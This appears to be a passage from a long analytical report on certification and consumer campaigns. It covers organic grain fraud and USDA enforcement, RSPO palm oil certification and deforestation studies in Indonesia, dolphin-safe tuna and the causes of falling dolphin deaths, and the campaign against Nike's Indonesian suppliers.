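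### Fraud and the 2024 rule

Organic grain looks the same as grain from a sprayed field but can sell for more than twice as much. In 2019 a federal court in Iowa sentenced Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, to just over ten years in prison for passing off ordinary grain as organic between 2010 and 2017. Most of his more than $142 million in sales were fraudulent. Delbridge and colleagues mention 2017 press reports of conventional feed grain imported as organic, and of a large organic dairy that appeared to be breaking the rules.

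The civil penalty alone was a weak deterrent. In 2009 the maximum was $11,000 per violation. At the 2006 premium, a seller would have gained that much by mislabelling 1,200 bushels of soybeans, the conventional crop of about 26 acres. Most of the deterrence must come from the threat of prison, which works only if someone notices the fraud.

USDA responded with the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, published in 2023 and compulsory from 19 March 2024. It requires certification for many brokers, traders, importers and exporters of organic goods who previously did not need it. Every organic import now needs an electronic certificate, and containers used to ship or store organic goods must carry labels that allow an auditor to trace them. This should make it harder to slip conventional grain into the supply as goods pass between companies. A certified farmer can still lie about which field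 a load came from, and to catch that an inspector has to compare the amount sold with what the certified acres could have grown.

### Paying farmers to convert

Under the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy, its system of farm payments, member states support organic farming with public money, so conversion does not depend only on the price premium. In 2022 organic land made up 28% of farmland in Austria, 23% in Estonia, 20% in Sweden and 18% in Italy. Farmers in these countries can use an organic label, but so can American farmers, so the label alone is unlikely to explain why these shares are so much higher than the American one.

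Subsidies are the obvious explanation for a high organic share of farmland, but comparing countries doesn't prove it. Uruguay had 20% of its farmland under organic management and Australia 15%, and about 97% of Australia's organic land is extensive grazing. Land left unsprayed for three years can qualify at once, so a country with a lot of rough pasture can reach a high share with little change in farming. Subsidies also have limits. The European Commission wants 25% of EU farmland to be organic by 2030, and IFOAM, the international federation of organic movements, considers this unlikely without substantial changes to policies and budgets.

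The United States first paid farmers to convert to organic farming under a 2008 law, up to $20,000 a year each. In 2022 USDA announced a $300 million programme to help more farmers convert. By June 2024, one part of it had committed $12.1 million to farmers for contracts covering 15,667 acres, or about $770 an acre. At that rate, bringing another 1% of American cropland into the scheme would cost roughly $3 billion. Before 2008, federal support for organic farming consisted mainly of help with marketing and certification, so the half a percent of cropland that was organic in 2005 is a fair indication of what the label and the premium could achieve largely by themselves.

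### Farming on certified land

The clearest evidence that organic farmers work differently comes from USDA's surveys of dairies in 2005 and soybean farms in 2006. In the grazing months, 63% of organic dairies fed their cows mainly on pasture, compared with 18% of conventional ones. No organic dairies used the growth hormone rbST, compared with 17% of conventional ones. Almost all conventional soybean growers planted seed engineered to survive weedkiller, while no organic growers did.

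Selection accounts for some of this gap, since a small dairy that already grazed its cows had less to change and was probably more likely to join. But the standard bans the hormone, engineered seed and most synthetic chemicals outright, and the average organic dairy had spent two and a half years in transition, which suggests that many had to change their practices.

The overall environmental benefit is harder to estimate. Greene cites studies that found less pesticide residue, richer soil and more wildlife on organic land. But without weedkiller, farmers must control weeds in other ways, such as ploughing, which can expose soil to erosion. Among soybean growers, 36% of organic farmers used a mouldboard plough, which turns the soil over, compared with 5% of conventional farmers. The organic soybean yield was also a third lower, partly because most organic growers planted lower-yielding varieties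 meant for human food. To the extent that organic methods reduce yields, farmers need more land to grow the same amount, which per-acre comparisons leave out.

Greene concluded in 2009 that the national standard was only modestly reducing the environmental harm from conventional farming because so few farmers had adopted it. Certified land made up about 0.5% of American farmland then and, by the official count, 0.6% in 2021.

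## Certified palm oil

Palm oil, pressed from the fruit of a tropical tree, goes into margarine, chocolate, soap, cosmetics and fuel. Shoppers rarely buy it on its own, so most of the demand for certified palm oil comes from manufacturers and retailers that don't want a reputation for destroying rainforest. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance but no additionality*, attribute about 34% of Indonesian deforestation from 2001 to 2019 to the crop. Satellites record forest loss every year, so researchers can check directly whether a label protected the forest, whereas the surveys of organic farms mostly had to rely on what farmers reported.

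### The Roundtable and its standard

The main certifier is the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), a nonprofit association whose members include growers, traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups. According to *EU–Asian–American Partnership for a Third Industrial Revolution*, companies led its founding in 2004, after reports that plantations were causing rainforest destruction and land grabs.

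A grower certifies a mill together with the plantations that supply it, and independent auditors check both against the standard. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules that applied until 2018. Growers could not plant on primary (mature natural) forest or land of high conservation value that they had cleared after November 2005. They also had to leave vegetation along rivers, avoid using fire, obey the law, get the consent of local communities and plant no more than 100 hectares on peat, a waterlogged soil that holds a lot of carbon. But they could clear forest that loggers had already degraded, a compromise between the companies and the campaign groups. They also did not have to publish the boundaries of their high-conservation-value areas, so outsiders could not use satellites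 to check whether the trees there were still standing.

RSPO members who cleared land without first assessing its conservation value must compensate for the clearing. By the end of 2024 the RSPO had approved 356 compensation plans covering about 140,000 hectares, according to its *Impact Update 2025* (2025). That area equals a third of the land members had set aside for conservation, so breaches of this rule were common.

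### Who buys it, and how

Manufacturers can buy certified oil kept separate from ordinary oil, a mixture of the two (called mass balance), or credits, which are certificates traded separately from the oil. The RSPO lets manufacturers claim that a product contains certified oil only if that oil was kept separate. Those using mixed oil or credits may claim only that the product contributes to the production of certified oil. In 2024, 328 of the 524 certified mills sold only under mass balance.

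RSPO members grew 39% of the world's palm oil in 2024, and certified oil made up 20% of the world total, or 16.2 million tonnes, according to RSPO's *ACOP 2025 reporting is approaching*. Members had therefore certified only about half of their output. The certified share has barely grown since RSPO's *Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil impacts report 2014* (2014) reported it as 18%.

Relying on manufacturers helps campaigners, who would struggle to reach thousands of growers or millions of shoppers, because the trade passes through a few large companies. Stigler and colleagues counted 2,644 Indonesian plantations but only 32 corporate groups that refine the oil. By 2017 almost 400 companies dealing in palm oil, soy, timber or cattle had promised more sustainable sourcing, and over 55% of the promises mentioned certification. The RSPO also sets its members yearly targets for buying certified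 oil. Certificates for AI companies would likewise depend largely on business buyers.

Small farmers often have no certified mill nearby and sell credits instead. In 2024 buyers paid them $6.5 million for credits, but the number of groups selling rose from 85 to 116 and the average group's revenue fell by about a third. In November 2025 the chairman of the Oil Palm Smallholders Union said the credit market had practically stopped functioning, according to *FONAP and SPKS Raise Concerns Over Slumping Credit Market for Certified Smallholders* (2025). The RSPO puts credit sales for 2025 at $7.9 million, so the union's claim can't be true of the market as a whole. Many of its members may have found no buyers, though. This looks like the over-certification that holds down farmers' gains from fair trade coffee.

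### Matching plantations

Carlson and colleagues assembled maps of 2,331 Indonesian plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. Of these plantations, 163 were certified or about to be. They used satellite data to track forest loss from 2001 to 2015, defining forest as land that had more than 90% tree cover in 2000 and was not a tree plantation.

They then estimated each plantation's likelihood of certification from characteristics such as past deforestation, and matched certified plantations with uncertified ones on the same island that had similar odds. The matching used deforestation rates up to 2008, because the first Indonesian certificate came in 2009. They compared how the two groups changed after certification, using plantation and year fixed effects like those in the Costa Rican coffee study.

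Certification reduced deforestation by 33%. Certified plantations lost 6.6% of their remaining forest a year, and the researchers estimated that they would otherwise have lost 9.8%. At the certified rate, a plantation still loses half of its forest in about ten years, compared with about seven without certification. The effect was clear only in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where it reached 40%. It disappeared when the researchers used looser definitions of forest, with 30% or 60% tree cover, which is unsurprising because the standard did not protect most degraded forest.

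The researchers found no effect of certification on peat forest, though the sample was small. Fires were rarer on certified plantations, but this difference began years before certification, so they did not attribute it to the label.

By 2015 certification had prevented the loss of only about 21 square kilometres of forest, roughly 0.1% of the certified land, while certified plantations lost 91 square kilometres after they began the certification process.

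### Old plantations first

Certified oil palm plantations in Indonesia had little forest left to protect. In 2015 they held 330 square kilometres, or 0.86% of the forest remaining on the country's oil palm plantations. They had lost 84% of the forest they had in 2000, and about 97% of that loss came before they announced that they would seek certification. Uncertified plantations in the same analysis lost 38% of their forest.

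Because of this selection, certified plantations look worse than others on total forest loss since 2000. They look much better on hectares cleared in a recent year, since they had so few trees left to clear.

Companies usually certified their oldest plantations first, partly because a plantation needs a working mill before it can be certified. The average certified plantation dated from 1993, and by March 2017 none that began planting after 2008 had a certificate. Indonesian rules also require companies to use all the arable land they lease, including forest, so a company that keeps trees standing may break the law. Carlson and colleagues thought that companies might therefore avoid leasing forested land, leaving others to decide what happens to it.

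Another possibility is that some companies rushed to clear forest before the rules applied to them. To test this, the researchers matched plantations on their records only up to 2003, the year before the RSPO existed. Between four and eight years before certification, the plantations that were later certified cleared 36% more than their matches. They cleared 20% less afterwards, but that reduction could easily be due to chance. The earlier surge may only mean that these plantations were at the stage when companies clear land for planting. If companies were instead responding to the coming rules, the 33% estimate is too favourable, because it counts the drop in clearing after certification but not the extra clearing before it.

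### Clearing on other people's land

Certification might also push clearing elsewhere. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, looked for this in Kalimantan from 2004 to 2016. They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over the areas that supply palm oil mills. For each forested point outside the certified plantations, they calculated two yearly measures of exposure to certification: the certified share of the plantations belonging to the company that held the land, and the certified share of the capacity of all mills within 82 kilometres.

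They also separated two legal zones. Growing oil palm is largely illegal in the state forest estate, while the rest of the land is open to farming, although much of it is still covered in trees. The researchers used their estimates to simulate how much forest would have remained by 2016 if nobody had been certified:

| Land in Kalimantan | Forest saved by certification (km²) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
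| Certified plantations | +28 | +19 to +37 |
| Uncertified land in the state forest estate | +49 | +7 to +141 |
| Uncertified land open to farming | −46 | −72 to −18 |
| All uncertified land | +7 | −51 to +97 |

Each figure is the median of 1,000 simulations, so the rows do not add up exactly.

On land open to farming, leakage was larger than the forest saved inside certified plantations. But the state forest gained about as much as the farming land lost, so the net effect outside certified land was close to zero and could have been positive or negative. The researchers' best explanation is that certified mills asked their suppliers for proof that the fruit came from legal land. That would have made fruit from the state forest harder to sell, so small farmers would have cleared legal land instead. The researchers couldn't test this directly. They found no sign that certified companies moved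 their clearing to their own uncertified plantations.

Certification seems to have helped enforce Indonesian land law, which a foreign label might not be expected to do, but protecting one forest while another is cleared does little for the climate or wildlife. The median estimate was that certification saved 52 square kilometres of forest in total, and 19% of the simulations showed no benefit. Plantations in Kalimantan lost 14,432 square kilometres of forest after the first certificate, and even the highest estimate of the forest saved is under 2% of that.

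Leakage doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison group much, since the estimated effect inside certified plantations hardly changed when Heilmayr and colleagues allowed for spillovers.

### The stricter rule of 2018

These two studies tested an old rule. In late 2018 the RSPO began to require growers to identify and protect forests that store a lot of carbon, which closed much of the gap for logged forest. It also began to require legal sourcing from outside suppliers. The studies' satellite data end in 2015 and 2016, so they can't show whether the stricter rule works.

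Certification has also made company promises easier to check. The RSPO publishes audit reports with plantation boundaries, which growers elsewhere in the industry often keep secret, and the researchers relied on these maps. Kimberly Carlson told Mongabay (*Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much*, 2017) that the findings did not mean everybody should abandon the scheme, but that the standard at the time was too weak for companies that had promised zero deforestation.

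The RSPO's own figures are poor evidence of certification's effect. Its *Certified sustainable palm oil market share signals potential for 40* (2026) reports that members protect 551,637 hectares, but not how much of that land they would have cleared otherwise. For greenhouse gases, the 2025 update compares members' new plantings with a worst case in which growers damage or exploit all the land, including the conservation areas. Few growers would do this, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

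The best recent evidence concerns companies' zero-deforestation pledges. Stigler and colleagues traced Indonesian plantations to the companies that owned the mills they supplied, and compared 328 plantations linked to a pledge with 164 linked to companies without one. From 2001 to 2012, before companies put the pledges into practice, both groups lost about 7.1% of their forest to oil palm each year. From 2018 to 2020, the plantations linked to a pledge lost 0.48% a year and the others 0.62%. Companies had largely kept their pledges, but clearing had fallen almost as much on the plantations not linked to one.

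The researchers suggest that there was little forest left to clear, that palm oil prices were low, and that the government had restricted new plantations. The comparison group lost only 0.62% a year, so even a fully effective pledge could not have made much difference. The pledges may also have discouraged clearing by growers who had not made one. Only 47% of the links between a refiner and a mill lasted from one year to the next, so these growers had reason not to clear land that a future buyer might object to. If so, the study understates the pledges' effect. Pledges could matter more if prices rise and clearing becomes profitable again, so the researchers advise companies to keep them.

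### The European deforestation law

The European Union's Deforestation Regulation makes deforestation-free sourcing compulsory for palm oil, cattle, cocoa, coffee, rubber, soy and timber, and for products made from them. A company that sells these goods in the EU must show that they do not come from land deforested after 2020 and that they were produced in line with local law. It must also file an electronic statement that it has made the necessary checks.

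Trellis' *Europe anti deforestation law delayed what to expect 2026* (2025) recounts that the law was due to apply to larger companies in December 2024, then December 2025, and then December 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported in May that the European Commission had ruled out another postponement. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave the starting date as 30 December 2026. Most of the smallest companies have until 30 June 2027.

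A law solves the problem of take-up, at least for goods sold in Europe, because growers with a lot of forest can't stay out of the scheme and keep selling there. Leakage remains a problem, since oil from newly cleared land can go to countries without such a rule. The law may also change little in Indonesia at first. Stigler and colleagues expect the vast majority of oil from large plantations there to qualify, because companies cleared the land well before 2020. They also warn that European buyers may cut their risk by dealing with fewer suppliers and dropping small farmers, who could then lose sales even if they haven't cleared any forest.

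## Dolphin-safe tuna

In 1990 three canners sold most of the tuna in the United States, whereas palm oil reaches manufacturers through a few dozen refiners. After a consumer boycott, all three canners promised to stop buying tuna caught by chasing dolphins, and Congress passed a labelling law before the end of the year. The fishery killed about 98,000 dolphins in 1989 and 859 in 2024, but the boycott and the label caused less of that decline than one might assume from the dates.

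### Why boats chase dolphins

In the eastern tropical Pacific, off the coast from Mexico to Peru, large yellowfin tuna swim with schools of dolphins. When the dolphins move away, the tuna follow, as Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues (2021) explain in *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem*. Dolphins are easy to see from a ship, so fishermen look for them to find the tuna. In a method called a dolphin set, speedboats herd the dolphins together, and the ship lays a net up to two kilometres long around the whole school and closes it at the bottom. The crew wants only the tuna, but dolphins that get tangled in the net drown.

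Crews soon found ways to release the dolphins. In a manoeuvre called backdown, the ship reverses until the far edge of the net dips under water and the dolphins can escape over it. From 1971 American captains also fitted panels of finer mesh, which tangle fewer dolphins. Deaths fell from an estimated 550,000 in 1961 to about 21,000 in 1979. But the US Marine Mammal Protection Act, passed in 1972, restricted only American boats, and many of them registered in other countries while foreign fleets grew. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages the fishery, lists about 132,000 deaths in 1986, 99,000 in 1987, 81,000 in 1988 and 98,000 in 1989 in its *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025). These are estimates, because observers sailed on only some trips.

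### The film and the boycott

Environmental groups had been boycotting canned tuna since the early 1970s without persuading canners to stop buying tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins. In 1987 Sam LaBudde, a biologist, worked undercover on a Panamanian tuna boat and filmed dolphins dying in the nets. An 11-minute version of the film first aired in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Film Turns Tide for Dolphins at StarKist Tuna* (1990). LaBudde, backed by the campaign group Earth Island Institute, urged students to boycott tuna and petition Heinz, which owned StarKist, the world's largest tuna canner.

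StarKist tracked the public reaction through focus groups and phone calls, but worried about finding another source of fish. In December 1989 Jerry Moss, a record company chairman and member of Earth Island, had lunch with Anthony O'Reilly, the head of Heinz, and told him that people would pay extra to have dolphins left alone. On 12 April 1990 Heinz announced that StarKist would stop buying tuna caught with dolphins. Danaher and Mark recount that the other two big brands, Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea, made the same promise within hours.

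Lost sales probably weren't the main reason Heinz gave in. Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, estimated that in the three months after the film, tuna's share of spending on canned fish and meat was about 0.7 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of roughly 4% of tuna sales. The figure is uncertain because their data begin in April 1988, after the film first aired. Even if it is right, a loss that small would hardly have forced Heinz to act two years later. Heinz was more likely worried about its reputation, since it also sold many other foods.

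### What the label did to sales

The Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act of November 1990 set the conditions for calling tuna dolphin-safe. Tuna caught by a large boat in the eastern tropical Pacific qualifies only if the boat did not set its nets on dolphins at any time during the trip and an observer confirms this. Unlike a certification mark, the label has no single owner. Companies can use their own designs, and a false claim breaks federal trade law.

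Teisl and colleagues used monthly checkout data from 3,000 American supermarkets, running to December 1995, to see whether the label changed what people bought. They modelled how shoppers divided their spending among tuna, other canned seafood, canned red meat and luncheon meat. In simplified form,

*tuna's share of spending = trend + prices + total spending + advertising + season + news coverage + c × label*

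The label variable was 0 before April 1990, rose along an S-shaped curve for 18 months as more shoppers noticed the label, and then stayed at 1. The estimate of its coefficient, *c*, was 0.007 or 0.009, depending on a technical assumption, so the label raised tuna's share of the spending by a little under one percentage point. The paper's other estimates imply that this share was about 19%, so the label increased tuna sales by 4 or 5%. The gain made up for about two years of tuna's decline relative to luncheon meat.

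This result is weaker evidence than the supermarket experiment with fair trade coffee. Nearly all tuna carried the label after 1990, so there was no unlabelled tuna for comparison, and the researchers could not separate the label's effect from that of the canners' announcement. They also tried three models of how the label's effect built up and kept the one that fitted best. Of the other two, one also showed a gain and one showed no significant effect. Two earlier studies, with only 30 months of data after the label appeared, found no significant effect either.

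The researchers estimated that the label was worth half a cent to 1.3 cents a month to an average household, or 6 to 16 cents a year. O'Reilly had told reporters that the change could add "a couple or more cents" to the price of a can, according to The Roanoke Times. At two cents a can, the average household would have been willing to pay the extra cost of three to eight cans a year.

### What reduced the deaths

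The International Marine Mammal Project, Earth Island's campaign, credits its dolphin-safe programme with saving about 90,000 dolphins a year, which is nearly the whole fall in annual dolphin deaths since 1989. But the American label protects dolphins directly only if boats stop setting nets on them, and most of the fleet never stopped. Boats made 11,175 dolphin sets in 2025 and killed 942 dolphins, according to the IATTC's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026). Dolphin sets brought in 69% of the yellowfin catch in 2024.

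Total deaths equal the number of dolphin sets multiplied by the average deaths per set. Joseph (1995), who was then the IATTC's director, used this in *Comments on Earth Island Institute's Statement on ETP Bycatch & Dolphin-Safe Fishing* to work out what had changed. Between 1986 and 1994 the number of sets fell by 27%, while deaths per set fell by 96%. Had boats made 27% fewer sets without taking more care, they would still have killed about 96,000 dolphins in 1994. They killed about 4,100. Joseph had an interest in crediting the fishermen, whom his organisation had been training since 1980, but observers' records also show crews getting better at releasing dolphins:

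| Year | Dolphin deaths | Sets with no deaths | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 132,169 | 38% | |
| 1989 | 98,451 | 45% | |
| 1990 | 53,874 | 54% | Canners' promise; US labelling law |
| 1991 | 27,127 | 62% | US bans Mexican tuna |
| 1992 | 15,539 | 73% | Fishing countries agree on a limit for each boat |
| 1993 | 3,601 | 84% | |
| 2024 | 859 | 96% | |

The canners' promise changed where American boats fished. Of the 35 that had fished in the region before the promise, five were left by the end of 1995, and many of the rest had moved to the western Pacific. But American boats had been killing fewer than 20,000 dolphins a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Please Pass the ‘Dolphin Safe’ Tuna*, so even if they had all left at once, their departure would explain less than half of the fall in dolphin deaths in 1990. Foreign boats could sell their catch elsewhere, and by December 1990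 Earth Island was complaining that Italian canneries were buying the rejected yellowfin cheaply.

American import rules explain the early fall in dolphin deaths better than the canners' policies or the label do, because the rules rewarded fleets for killing fewer dolphins. The canners and the label gave a captain who released every dolphin alive no advantage over one who drowned hundreds. Under 1988 amendments to the Marine Mammal Protection Act, countries exporting tuna to the United States had to keep their fleets' dolphin death rates comparable to those of American boats. The United States banned Mexican tuna in February 1991 and later banned tuna from eleven other countries.

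The international limits came too late to explain most of the decline in absolute numbers, since deaths had already fallen by 84% between 1989 and 1992, but their timing fits the further drop that followed. In the La Jolla Agreement of 1992, the fishing countries gave each boat its own yearly limit, agreed to put observers on all large boats, and set up a panel to review violations. Deaths fell by 77% the following year. A boat that reaches its limit must stop setting nets on dolphins until the next year. Because each boat has its own limit, careless captains can't use up a shared allowance and stop careful ones from fishing. In 2024 the limit averaged 41 dolphins, and no boat exceeded it.

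The evidence suggests that the import rules and training caused the early improvement, and that the boat limits were the reason dolphin deaths fell so far and stayed low. The label may have helped indirectly, since Ballance and colleagues think that foreign fleets accepted the limits largely because they wanted to return to the American market. Several countries expected the United States to let tuna from sets without any deaths carry the label, but in 2004 a federal court ordered the government to keep the original definition. Joseph had feared that countries might abandon the limits without this reward, yet deaths fell from 1,469 in 2004 to 886 in 2006 and have stayed below 1,300 a year since.

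### Whether the dolphins recovered

Nobody knows how far the dolphins have recovered, though fewer deaths should have let their numbers grow. In 1993 scientists estimated that the fishery had reduced the northeastern offshore spotted dolphin population to 19% of its original size and the eastern spinner dolphin population to 44%. Surveys from 1998 to 2000 did not show the expected growth of 4% a year. Surveys in 2003 and 2006 produced higher counts, though with wide margins of error, and there has been no full survey since.

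The chase itself may harm dolphins. Around 2000, the average northeastern offshore spotted dolphin was chased about eleven times a year and netted about three times. Calves may lose their mothers in the chase and die later, unseen by observers. The IATTC filmed sets with drones between 2023 and 2025 to find out how often mothers and calves are separated. If the chase does substantial harm, that is a good argument for the strict American definition, since the boat limits cover only the deaths that observers see.

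### Why the canners could agree so quickly

The campaign needed to persuade very few companies, because the three canners sold 70% of the tuna in the United States. One lunch with the head of Heinz could matter more than thousands of letters to fishermen. Once StarKist had switched to dolphin-safe tuna, its rivals risked being known as the brands that still killed dolphins.

The canners could also buy other tuna. Yellowfin made up only a quarter of the American tuna catch, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for the Dolphins*, and boats could catch it away from dolphins. Albacore, also popular, doesn't swim with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Dolphin Demise* reported that less than 10% of the world's tuna catch involved killing dolphins. Switching had some cost, since the yellowfin that swim with dolphins are large and particularly good for canning, but it was far cheaper than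 replacing palm oil would be.

The dolphin-safe campaign had the advantage that the harm was easy to film and the rule was easy to state. An observer on a tuna boat only has to record whether the crew set its nets on dolphins, whereas an auditor of a palm oil plantation has to decide which forest is valuable enough to protect. Many boats also already had observers. The 1988 amendments required one on every American boat, and by the late 1980s 40 to 50% of foreign boats' trips carried one. Even so, Earth Island was soon disputing Bumble Bee's dolphin-safe claims and calling for another boycott. Such disputes would have been much harder to settle without observers. Few campaigns have all of these advantages, so the success of this one is a poor guide to how often boycotts work.

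### Harm to other animals

Boats that avoid dolphins can look for tuna under floating logs or for schools swimming on their own. Logs also attract many other animals, which end up in the net. *An ecological view of the tuna–dolphin problem* (Hall, 1998) reports that nets set around logs usually catch tens to hundreds of times as many unwanted animals as nets set around dolphins. Crews also throw back 20 to 25% of the tuna caught around logs, mostly because the fish are small, compared with less than 1% of the tuna caught around dolphins.

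Joseph used 1993 data to calculate how many other animals would die if boats caught the same amount of tuna with log sets instead of dolphin sets. For each dolphin saved, boats would kill and discard about 19,500 tuna, and would also kill 138 mahi-mahi and 25 sharks and rays. They would kill about one sea turtle for every 14 dolphins saved. These ratios are high partly because few dolphins were still dying by then. At the 1986 death rate, about 25 times higher, the same switch would have killed roughly one shark or ray for each dolphin saved. The case for avoiding dolphin sets was therefore much stronger when the campaign began than a few years later.

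Earth Island replied that most of the fish reproduce far faster than dolphins, and that there was no evidence of harm to any species other than dolphins. Joseph pointed out that this ignored sharks and turtles, which also breed slowly. The feared switch to log sets mostly did not happen in the eastern Pacific, where their number rose by only 4% after 1990. Some of the harm probably moved with the American boats to the western Pacific, where log sets killed similar animals at similar rates.

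### The challenge at the World Trade Organization

The USDA Economic Research Service uses dolphin-safe tuna as an example of a label that may be insufficient on its own but preferable to import rules that would cause trade disputes. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), sided with Mexico against the US import ban, though the ruling was never formally adopted. In 2008 Mexico also challenged the label itself at the WTO, arguing that it discriminated against Mexican tuna.

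Mexico's best argument was that the strict rules applied only to the eastern tropical Pacific. Tuna from other oceans could carry the label with much less checking, even though boats there also killed dolphins, some in coastal gillnets. The WTO ruled against the United States in 2012. The United States tightened its rules for other oceans in 2013 and again in 2016. The WTO found the 2013 changes inadequate and in 2017 authorised Mexico to impose $163 million a year in trade sanctions. The WTO's appeal judges accepted the revised label rules in 2018.

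The United States kept its definition of dolphin-safe, and because of the dispute it checked tuna from other oceans more carefully. In 2017 an alliance of four Mexican companies that catches tuna by setting nets around dolphins got a different label, from the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries.

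## Sweatshop campaigns and the record of consumer boycotts

Observers on tuna boats could count dead dolphins, so it was possible to check whether fewer died after the canners' promise. Campaigners against sweatshops, factories with very low pay and harsh conditions, had no such observers, but the Indonesian government surveyed nearly all of the country's larger manufacturers every year and asked what they paid. Indonesia was a main target of the 1990s campaign against Nike, Adidas and Reebok, and two economists used the survey to find out whether the campaign raised workers' wages.

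### The campaign against Nike's suppliers

The three brands bought their shoes and clothes from contractors, as most of their rivals did. Jeff Ballinger, an activist who had studied workers at Nike's Indonesian suppliers, wrote about them in Harper's in 1992. CBS aired a report the next year, and in 1994 outlets including The New York Times, Rolling Stone and The Economist ran critical articles. Boycotts and advertising campaigns spread to hundreds of college campuses. Nike drew more blame than other companies with similar suppliers because activists targeted large firms with popular brands, according to research by Tim Bartley and Curtis Child summarized by The Society Pages.

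Activists wanted the brands to make their suppliers pay workers more and treat them better. The brands signed codes of conduct, and Nike eventually had 85 people working full time on labour and environmental standards in its suppliers' countries.

The United States government was pressing Indonesia at the same time. Between 1987 and 1995 American groups filed seven petitions asking for Indonesia's preferential tariffs to be withdrawn over violations of labour rights. The petitions concerned matters such as the right to organise and to strike, and none concerned wages. But the Indonesian government responded mainly by raising the minimum wage, which doubled in real terms, and made only small changes to its restrictions on unions. Anyone who only compared wages before and after the campaign would therefore credit activists with the effect of the minimum wage.

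### Wages at the targeted factories

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants that the campaign targeted with growth at other plants. Two earlier versions of the study, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004) and *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005), describe the method and results in detail. They cover 1990 to 1996, because a currency crisis in 1997 upset the whole economy. The 2005 version gives average yearly pay for production workers, in 1996 dollars:

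| Type of plant | 1990 | 1996 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters of textiles, clothing and shoes | $623 | $886 | 42% |
| Other exporters | $824 | $905 | 10% |
| Foreign-owned, textiles, clothing and shoes | $756 | $967 | 28% |
| Other foreign-owned | $1,517 | $1,618 | 7% |
| Domestic, textiles, clothing and shoes | $459 | $613 | 34% |
| Other domestic | $483 | $661 | 37% |

Exporters of clothing and shoes raised pay four times as fast as other exporters, but much of that gap is probably due to the minimum wage, which came to nearly $800 a year by 1996. Other exporters already paid more than that on average in 1990, while clothing and shoe exporters paid less and had to raise pay to comply. Domestic plants, which activists mostly ignored, also raised pay by about a third.

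The economists therefore calculated how far each plant had to go. They defined the gap as the percentage difference between the 1996 minimum wage and the plant's own 1990 wage, and counted it as zero for plants already above the minimum. In simplified form, they estimated

*wage growth = baseline + b × gap + c × targeted industry + plant and worker characteristics*

where *c* measures the extra wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants that made textiles, clothing or shoes. The estimate of *b* was about 0.52. The average gap was 50%, so the minimum wage raised real pay by about 25% at an average plant. The estimates of *c* depended on the method, and ranged from about 10% to 25% over the six years.

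The 2005 version also contains a stricter comparison within the clothing and shoe industries. The economists identified the districts where suppliers of Nike, Reebok and Adidas had attracted press attention, and compared exporters and foreign-owned plants there with similar plants elsewhere. Real wages rose by 20 to 25% more in the targeted districts. A boom in world demand for sports shoes would have helped shoe exporters everywhere, so it can't easily explain a difference between districts.

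Supervisors and office staff at the targeted plants did not gain as the machinists did, which counts against the possibility that these plants were simply doing well and sharing the profits. This check is good but imperfect, since a factory that was expanding quickly and short of machinists might have raised only the machinists' pay. The result held, though, when the economists controlled for growth in output.

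### Why a $50 fine became expensive to ignore

Many Indonesian companies ignored the minimum wage. In 1995 less than 40% of domestic plants paid their production workers the minimum on average, compared with 70% of foreign-owned ones. Harrison and Scorse explain this with a model of a company deciding whether to obey. To a first approximation, it obeys if

*expected penalty ÷ number of workers > minimum wage − wage it would otherwise pay*

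The expected penalty depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. In the mid-1990s the fine was about $50. A factory that underpaid each of 400 workers by $100 a year would save $40,000, so the law alone gave it almost no reason to comply.

Bad publicity raised the penalty for underpaying workers if a company supplied famous brands, and the 2004 estimates fit this explanation closely. The average plant raised wages by about half a percent for each 1% gap between its wages and the legal minimum. Exporters of clothing and shoes raised them by about 1%, closing the gap completely, and that difference accounted for all of their extra wage growth. So the campaign seems to have worked by making these exporters obey a minimum wage that other companies evaded, and it might have achieved much less if the government had not been raising the minimum at the same time.

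The increase cost the brands little. Factory labour in developing countries accounted for about 4% of the cost of a $90 Nike shoe in 1998, or $3.60. Nike probably acted because it was worried about its name, which its chief executive admitted in 1998 had become synonymous with slave wages. It was not responding to a collapse in sales, since its share of the world footwear market rose by almost half during the 1990s.

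### Jobs, closures and conditions

Critics of the campaign, including the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, warned that higher labour costs could lead to job losses. The minimum wage reduced employment by as much as 10% over the period, but the campaign does not seem to have reduced it. Between 1990 and 1996 the average exporter of clothing and shoes grew from 404 production workers to 766, while the average exporter in other industries shrank from 400 to 297. The industry was booming, so employment might have grown more without the campaign, but the economists found no significant effect in either direction.

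Harrison and Scorse report that the campaign led to lower profits, less investment and a higher probability of closure for smaller plants. In the 2004 draft, however, the extra closures were among exporters with at least 100 workers, and a plant's wage increases were not linked to its chances of closing, so it is unclear how many closures the campaign caused. Lower investment could also have reduced employment after 1996, which the study would have missed. By then, Nike and other foreign firms were moving some production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia. If conditions there were worse, the move offset some of the gains in Indonesia, but nobody has measured how much.

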